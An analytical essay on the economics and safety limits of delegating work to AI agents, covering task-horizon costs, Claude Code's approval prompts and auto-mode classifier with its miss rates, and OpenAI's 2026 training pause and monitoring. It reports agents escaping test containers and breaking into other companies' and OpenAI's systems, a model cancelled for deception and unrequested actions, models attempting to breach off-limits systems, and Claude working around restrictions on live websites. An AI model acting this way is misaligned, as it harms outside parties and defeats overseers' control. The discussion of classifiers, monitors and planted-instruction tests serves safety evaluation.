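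This makes retries much less useful. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. Its first attempt succeeds on half of all tasks, as the horizon implies. But after one failure, the task is twice as likely to be one the agent always fails as one with mixed results, so a second attempt has only a 17% chance of success. An attempt and its check cost 18% of what the person would, so the second attempt is no longer worth making. The company does better to try each task once and give the failures to a person, which on average costs 68% as much as having the person do everything, compared with 36% if attempts were independent.

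Trying once is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is greater than r + s. Under the half-life model, this gives the same limit of about 2.5 horizons. So correlated failures can leave the limit unchanged and mainly reduce how much the company saves on tasks within it.

If a check misses some failures, a larger share of the results that pass will be wrong on longer tasks, because the agent fails more often. Suppose again that the attempts are independent, and that the check catches 90% of failures. At one horizon, 9% of the results that pass would be wrong. At 2.5 horizons, almost a third would be wrong, because the agent produces more than four failures for every success. The delegation sum would also have to include the cost of these uncaught errors, so the true break-even point comes earlier.

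### Are agents becoming more expensive?

All these calculations assume that running an agent costs much less than paying a person to do the same task. If the two cost the same, even an agent that never failed would save no money, and price would limit delegation.

In December 2025, Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the best agents might be getting close to that point. Ord defined an agent's "hourly" cost as the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If this hourly cost rises as horizons grow, METR's trend shows when a task first becomes possible, but companies may have to wait longer to afford it.

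To answer the question, Ord used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots the horizon each model reaches as its budget per task increases. METR's total spending was unsuitable because, to find a model's best performance, METR keeps running it until more tokens stop helping, and sometimes long after that. On each model's curve, Ord marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%.

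At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. The models cost much more closer to the limit of what they could do. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour and o3 to $350, while GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spots and the saturation points.

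Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but listed several weaknesses. The chart covered few models, and Ord had not plotted hourly cost against release date. The prices for some of OpenAI's models seemed to be estimates based on o1, an older and particularly expensive model, so the real costs could be several times lower.

A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong reached the opposite conclusion using METR's records of individual runs. For each model, the author selected solved tasks whose length was within about 30% of the model's 50% horizon, estimated the cost of each run from its token count, and divided that by the human cost of the same task. The median ratio for current frontier models was roughly 3%, with no upward trend across successive models.

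The author also estimated how fast horizons would have grown if companies had refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of the human cost. He fitted one curve for the chance that a model solves a task of a given length, and another for the chance that a successful run stays under the cap. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a model succeeds within the cap. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task for which this chance is at least 50%. Since 2024 it has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps as low as 1/32 of the human cost.

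The two analyses disagree mainly because Ord's budget and Ord's horizon refer to different tasks. The budget in METR's chart is the most an agent may spend on any one task. To reach a 50% horizon of about two hours, a model also has to solve some much longer tasks, and the budget has to be large enough for those, but Ord divides it by two hours. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task before its measured horizon reached that range. The LessWrong author calculates that this method overstates the typical hourly cost by between 9 and 64 times, depending on the model. An error that varies so much could also create or hide a trend.

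### Selection effects in the 3% figure

The LessWrong figure excludes failed runs, which are about half of all attempts at the 50% horizon. They may well be the more expensive half, since agents in other tests used more tokens on problems they could not solve. Including them raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, but changed it little for most other models. At the 80% horizon, where the analysis excludes fewer runs, the ratio also stayed below 1 with no upward trend.

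In the same data, longer tasks had lower cost ratios than shorter ones, probably also because of selection. Models solve only a few very long tasks, and these are likely to be the ones with an unusually quick solution. The lower ratios are therefore not good evidence that agents become more economical as tasks get longer.

These problems affect the level more than the trend, because they apply to old and new models alike. The 3% is also uncertain because it is a median, while a company that makes many attempts pays the mean, which a few very expensive runs can raise. The estimate could also be too high, because the author priced all tokens at the average of the input and output prices, while coding agents mostly reread input, often at a discount. The author compared the method with a few runs whose exact cost METR had recorded and found it reasonable.

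The LessWrong analysis is the better guide to what a company would pay for a task an agent can do, because it uses the costs of actual runs on such tasks. Ord's concern still applies to anyone paying for the most an agent can do, where each further gain costs more than the last. The break-even point does not depend much on the exact ratio. If it were 10% instead of 3%, retries with a 15% check would break even at 2 horizons instead of 2.5.

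### Work that a computer cannot score

METR's main measurements use tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR describes these tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

The November update added some tasks of this kind. In one, according to Faisal, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. None was good enough to use. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". In June, METR (2026) found a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized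 the wrong information.

Figures from inside AI companies, including those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), point the same way. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. On tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

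Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of that gap may come from how Naam extrapolated, which gives September's best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. If the ratio between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons still held, a model with a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week would have an 80% horizon of only about four hours. That is still about 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. A company that used METR's horizons to choose which research tasks to delegate would probably choose tasks that were far too long.

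*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on real projects that freelancers were paid to do, which are closer to what most companies would want to delegate. Evaluators compare each agent's deliverable with a human professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. Work that is nearly good enough gets no credit, which makes sense for a client who needs a finished product.

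The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic on November 9, 2026, reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. At 2.5%, trying an agent first would have been worthwhile only if running it and checking its work together cost less than 2.5% of the professional's fee, and reading a deliverable carefully could cost more than that by itself. At 41.3%, a client whose projects resembled those in the index could justify spending up to 41.3% of the fee on running the agent and checking its work, but would still have to reject more than half of the results.

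### Reliability or price

For long tasks whose results a person has to check, unreliability limits delegation much more than price does. At a 3% cost ratio, compute makes up a sixth of the cost of each attempt, and checking makes up the rest. Cheaper tokens lower only the compute cost, while a more reliable agent lowers both because it needs fewer attempts. Unreliability is still an economic limit, because a company would delegate longer tasks as soon as agents could finish them. Companies such as Uber cap spending even though each run is cheap, because many runs add up.

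Price matters more when a computer can check the work, as with mathematical proofs or software with thorough tests. If checks are free, cutting the cost ratio from 3% to 0.3% moves the break-even point from 5 horizons to more than 8. If each check takes 15% of the person's time, the same price cut moves it from 2.5 horizons to 2.7. Even with free checks, extra attempts help only on tasks the agent sometimes gets right.

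## Approval prompts in Claude Code

Tests can show that an agent's code works, but not what the agent did while writing it. Along the way it may have deleted someone's files or sent a password to an outside server, without leaving any trace in the finished code. Claude Code originally guarded against this by asking its user before every file change and every shell command. (A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, and can do anything from listing files to wiping a disk.)

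*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of an alternative, called this default "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged its main drawback, that nobody could start a large task and walk away. By August, auto mode had become the default for most individual users.

### How users wore the prompts down

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A careful user would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, but the comparison is weak because people often reject a plan when they prefer a different approach.

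Users' settings are better evidence. At some point, 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, even though the option that turns it on is called "dangerously skip permissions". By June, 49.5% of command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any code written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

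People also relaxed their supervision as they gained experience. In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic attributes both increases to experienced users watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

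Watching an agent can plausibly replace approving its actions for some kinds of mistake, but not all. Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical information or correct it, and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who is watching can redirect an agent that has misunderstood the task, but will probably be too late to stop a command that deletes a database in under a second.

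The study's conclusion that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle also rests partly on how long Claude worked without stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was steady across model releases, so something besides the models' ability had been keeping turns short, and approval prompts may have been part of it. Anthropic also notes that the product required manual approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may be users finding a setting they had already wanted.

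### Trust or fatigue

If users approved more prompts because agents had proved reliable, the prompts were an economic limit that was fading as expected. But if users did so because they were tired of being asked, the prompts were failing as a safety measure, even though agents were no safer.

Independent research suggests that fatigue was a large part of it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not, so ignorance of the risks does not explain this well. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, which would explain the pattern.

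*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide whether to delegate work to AI agents, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

The prompts also made careful review difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script, so even an alert user would have to read the script to make an informed decision.

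### How auto mode works

Auto mode uses a second AI model, called a classifier, to approve actions. Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because reading changes nothing and developers can usually undo the edits. Most shell commands and network requests go to the classifier, which blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for.

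Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code). Claude found branches on a shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. A separate filter scans the web pages and files that Claude reads for instructions planted by an attacker. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

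Anthropic accepted a higher risk of missing dangerous actions so that harmless ones would be interrupted less often. The classifier starts with a quick filter, and a slower second stage reconsiders anything the filter flags. In tests Anthropic published in March, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%. Because the tests included only 52 real cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

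Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checked every action carefully. It intended the feature for people who were skipping the prompts, and for tasks where careful approval took more effort than the extra safety was worth.

Anthropic (2026) nevertheless extended auto mode to the Pro plan in May and to outside cloud providers in June. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By September 28, when Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026) described it, a new version had made auto mode the default more widely. According to Anthropic's documentation, the default now covers interactive terminal sessions on every plan, although users can switch back and administrators can turn auto mode off. Organizations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start with manual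 approval.

### People compared with the classifier

To justify the change, Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

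Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. In this experiment, asking for a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

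Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue from repeated prompts, but fatigue explains only a small part of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

A likelier explanation is that participants had little reason to look closely, because they were not working on their own code or on real projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Developers with their own database at risk would probably do better, though the experiment does not show by how much. The task may also have favoured the classifier, which checks whether an action fits the user's request, because a command inserted by researchers may not fit the request at all. Anthropic, which sells the product, paid for the study.

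In an independent experiment, people who were asked to approve each of an agent's actions blocked at least as much overreach as automated review did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of tasks such as emails and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on automated review by a model, and a third set rules in advance. The third group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the first and 14.5 points less than the second. Yan's figures imply that the first group blocked about 60% of the overreach.

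The two experiments' results may differ so much because Yan's participants had far more to find. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so close attention quickly proved worthwhile, and 18 prompts are too few to cause much fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, a tester might see dozens of harmless prompts before the only dangerous one. Real coding sessions are more like Anthropic's experiment in this respect, but what the user stands to lose is different from both experiments.

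### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 by how much harm Claude had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. The comparison would be misleading if the system flagged one kind of session more readily than the other. For example, if it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Auto mode would have the higher overall rate if its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be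 flagged as manual sessions, but Anthropic does not give the flagging rates.

Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic (Vorwerck, 2026), describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because they involve more dangerous work. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, so each gives Claude more chances to do harm. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

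Tests by outside companies give some further support, although Anthropic arranged these too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs ran a test of planted instructions, in which no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, so the models' own resistance accounted for nearly all of that result.

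There is good evidence that auto mode is safer than no check, and reasonable evidence that it is safer than a user who approves prompts without reading them. Nobody has shown that it is safer than a developer who reads each prompt.

### What attention costs

As an agent does more work, the user has more approval prompts to answer and catches a smaller share of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions and found that each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

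If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes ten seconds to answer, a user with the testers' average detection rate would spend about 20 hours answering 7,400 prompts for every dangerous command caught. At the 5% rate, the user would spend about 56 hours answering 20,000 prompts. Spending that long could still be worthwhile if the command would have destroyed a company's database, but not if it would have deleted a file the user could restore in a minute.

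Approval prompts take time to answer, and the agent stops until somebody responds. People can't run four agents at once, or leave one working overnight, if each agent keeps asking for permission. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Part of that increase follows automatically from removing the prompts, but it indicates how often they stopped the work.

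The classifier avoids most of this burden. It uses a few extra tokens for each action it checks, and in August Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for those tokens. After a false alarm, Claude usually makes another attempt without involving a person.

Customers had started building their own versions of auto mode before it came out. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer named Kai Zhou made a prototype that used a small model to approve routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. Nuro's engineers hated answering prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip permissions altogether. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode was released.

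### A cheaper limit in place of the old one

Anthropic replaced the limit for most users with a classifier model that checks for risky actions. If it had only wanted to save attention, it could have made bypass mode the default, which would have saved even more. The classifier also refuses some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, even when the user asks for them. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

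Auto mode's effect on safety depends on what each person was doing before. It adds a check for someone who used bypass mode, but it may be a weaker check than the one it replaces for someone who used to read every prompt.

Human approval of each command was mainly an economic limit, even though Anthropic introduced it for safety. If agents never failed, they would never take unwanted actions, and users would have little reason to approve each one. Anthropic stopped requiring approval by default after a cheaper check did better in its tests, and there is no sign that its values had changed. In February it had already argued against laws requiring a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic benefits commercially when agents run for longer, but the tester study gives its argument some support where prompts are frequent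 and mostly harmless.

The classifier is harder to categorize as an economic or a deliberate limit. Anthropic designed it to guard against four dangers. A reliable agent would avoid three of them, namely overeagerness, honest mistakes and planted instructions. The fourth is a model that pursues its own goals. Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice, but a developer might keep the classifier to guard against it even if the agent had a perfect record, and to that extent the classifier is a deliberate limit.

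Some users have kept human approval for particular actions. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. He does not like Claude to act on his behalf in conversation, so better accuracy might not change his mind. Wu and colleagues also found that developers wanted more than reliability before granting agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. Much of this is still an economic concern, since an error costs less if someone can contain or undo it.

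Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Careful review is easier to justify there because a single mistake can be very expensive and the user has fewer actions to check. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode for this work, weighs the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be. He probably catches far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, since he is responsible for the systems and chooses when to look closely, but none of these studies measured people under those conditions.

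## Research agents at OpenAI and the training pause of 2026

In the summer of 2026, researchers at OpenAI delegated more work to agents than ever, while the company restricted what some of its agents could do. OpenAI published figures on both, so readers can compare economic and deliberate limits within one organization over the same few months.

### How much the researchers delegate

In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI said that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day on agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The median had been $14 in late March, according to Tunguz, an investor who analysed the figures. Over 21 working days, $600 a day comes to $12,600, more than eight times what Uber allowed each engineer per month for a single coding tool.

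These amounts use the prices OpenAI charges customers, which are probably higher than its own costs, though the agents still tie up scarce chips.

Until June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. This measures running time, so an agent that runs all day without making progress counts as much as one that finishes a project. Part of the growth comes from people running several agents at once. Earlier data from OpenAI show that by June the heaviest 1% of users of its coding agent, Codex, were regularly getting more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

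OpenAI says its agents have reached the level of a "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the tokens agents write. That small share is weak evidence by itself, because a decision about what to study next may fit in a paragraph, while the code to study it runs to thousands of lines. But it is consistent with the finding that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

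### What a badly chosen experiment wastes

An experiment in AI research usually means training or testing a model, which occupies chips for hours or weeks. Running the experiment can use far more compute than the agent uses to propose it. OpenAI lists compute among the factors that limit its progress and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. If an agent picks an uninformative experiment, the company loses the chip time, and a better experiment has to wait. If the agent also misreads the result, it may waste the next few experiments. Programmers in the early decades of computing also had to plan around expensive machine time.

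Suppose that designing an experiment costs D, running it costs G, and it produces a useful result with probability q. The average cost of a useful result is then:

(D + G)/q

In an invented example, a person uses $1,000 of working time on the design and half of their experiments are useful, while an agent uses $10 of tokens and 40% of its experiments are useful.

| Cost of running one experiment | Cost per useful result, person chooses | Cost per useful result, agent chooses |
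|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2,200 | **$275** |
| $3,950 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| $60,000 | **$122,000** | $150,025 |

The last row is roughly the cost of running 1,000 chips for a day at $2.50 an hour each. At that scale, making the agent's tokens free would save only $25 per useful result, so the comparison depends almost entirely on who chooses better.

An expert can be worth paying just to review an agent's experiment design. If an hour of the expert's time costs $120, an hour spent reviewing a $60,000 experiment pays for itself if it raises the chance of a useful result from 40% to 40.1%. This is a good economic reason for people to keep control of planning, even in a company where agents write most of the code. But a company with no other reason would hand planning over once agents chose better experiments than people and human review no longer helped.

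### How well agents choose experiments

Researchers often call this skill "research taste". It includes choosing a problem, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured everything except the choice of problem, on eight AI research tasks such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models.

To separate research taste from coding skill, the researchers split the work between two agents. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported the results. Human experts used the same coding agent but designed their experiments and interpreted the results without AI help. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first.

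Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. Their main measure is how much chip time a model needs to reach the same score as the expert. If a model needs 20 hours to match the score the expert reached in 40, its compute multiplier is 2. When the model finishes with the lower score, they compare its chip time with the time the expert needed to reach that score, and the multiplier is below 1.

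The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task from the whole comparison lowered its multiplier only to 2.25. The best available model's multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

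An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an expert. That comparison is less relevant to a company like OpenAI, because 40 hours on one chip costs only about $100, and with experiments that cheap, even an agent with mediocre taste would be a bargain. If a 2.3-fold saving in compute carried over to experiments that cost $60,000 each, it would be worth much more.

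There are several reasons to doubt that it would. TasteVal's tasks give accurate feedback, usually in under ten minutes, while researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and 0.54 is probably too low because the experts used for comparison could see their scores. METR (2026) raised a related concern in July that agents may do well on the textbook problems in research benchmarks without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading companies use.

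The multiplier also does not measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of the final result separately and found that it had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So recent models have become much faster at reaching a good result, but the quality of their results has improved more slowly.

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A company that scaled up a lucky result could waste weeks on thousands of chips, whereas the same mistake on one chip may waste an afternoon.

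A lack of original ideas may matter less than it seems. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. Combining and adapting known methods was apparently enough within 40 hours on one chip.

Agents may have more trouble choosing which problem to work on. In August, Anthropic published *TASTE*, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' preference 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and they estimated that a human researcher would score 77%. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) tested three newer models, and none scored clearly above chance.

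Cheaper tokens could still help indirectly, by letting agents think for longer before they run anything. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval includes the possibility of no improvement. If the effect is real, the extra thinking costs more than it saves on a single chip, but on a $60,000 experiment it would save about $16,500, enough to cover a lot of thinking.

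### The pause

OpenAI also stopped some work that it could afford and that its agents could do. The restrictions mostly affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A model learning to code, for example, has to run code, which it does inside containers meant to isolate each attempt from other systems.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. It later restored the service with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before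 paused AI development over safety concerns.

A second set of restrictions followed on August 7, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the July incident, might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. Forlini notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this point while it worked on safeguards.

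OpenAI then allowed Astra to run only in its most secure research environments. On August 18, 2026, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move there. OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

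The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though the company was still holding back some smaller runs on September 1. By then it had confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. Astra came out a few days later, at first only for businesses, Semafor reported. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before the company's staff can use them.

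### Where the compute went

In the week after August 7, the chip capacity OpenAI assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The capacity assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the capacity in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Total capacity in use therefore fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says this fits its researchers' accounts of finding other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra.

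A restriction on one model is easier to keep if the company can use the chips for other work, but it then does less to slow the company's research as a whole. OpenAI argues that discussions about the pace of AI progress should consider where restricted compute will go.

The 2% figure probably understates the sacrifice. Work on other models was presumably less valuable than work on Astra, or researchers would have been doing it already. The figure also covers only one week and excludes the earlier shutdown, which sharply reduced the compute used for reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not estimated how much the delays cost. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the compute used to investigate the July incident cost $4 million to $15 million, which would be only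 a small part of the total cost.

### What the monitoring costs

The additional monitoring continued after the pause ended. OpenAI now uses classifiers to inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

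OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference compute is what a model uses to produce output rather than to train. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute is monitored inference. If the share were 30%, for example, the monitoring would add 6% to the total. The company told The Register that it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

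For a researcher whose agents use $600 of Astra tokens a day, a 20% monitoring overhead would come to $120, or about an hour of an expert's time at the salary Jaffe and Sherburn assumed. Having a person watch several agents all day would cost far more. But the monitors look for unauthorized access, data theft and similar behaviour and do not check the quality of the research, so checking that is a separate expense.

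Cheaper tokens would lower the dollar cost of monitoring, but the overhead would still be 20% if the monitors ran on the same kind of chips. If compute were scarce, the chips used for monitoring would still be unavailable for research.

### How deliberate were the restrictions?

The restrictions on Astra are the clearest deliberate limit of the group. OpenAI imposed them because the model was so capable, and would have done so even if Astra had been cheaper or more reliable. *Path to Astra* warns that the model might take unauthorized actions and that people might use it to attack others. A perfectly reliable agent would not take unauthorized actions, at least as far as OpenAI could measure, but people could still use it for attacks because it would follow their instructions just as reliably.

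The July shutdown is a more mixed case. Any company would want to repair infrastructure that its own agents had broken into, and OpenAI could reasonably expect to lose customers after another incident. The shutdown would also have been unnecessary if the agents had never gone beyond their instructions. But the company then held back its largest run until it had stronger evidence about its models' behaviour, which is harder to explain as a repair. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, although the incident had made them more urgent.

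The median researcher's token use rose about 40-fold between late March and mid-August, which suggests that cost and unreliability were limiting researchers much less than before. But OpenAI tightened its safety restrictions over the summer because its agents were becoming more capable.

### Three other decisions

OpenAI made another costly safety decision in late September, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking first. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). So it was probably the company's best candidate for open-ended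 work.

The decision was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest, because a deceptive agent is a bad product. Customers would have had to spend more time checking its work, and the checks might have caught fewer mistakes. Still, OpenAI could have released the model and let customers decide whether to tolerate its deception.

GPT-6.1 also weakens the assumption that each new version of an agent is easier to trust. In a test OpenAI built after the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's alignment standards. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the cancellation left a gap of only weeks.

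In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping, though Anthropic called the impact minimal. The suspension probably makes the tests less realistic, since many customers' agents do have internet access. It mostly protects people outside the company, so for now it is a deliberate limit rather than an economic one. But Anthropic might well restore access once its models reliably stop at restrictions, with no change in its values.

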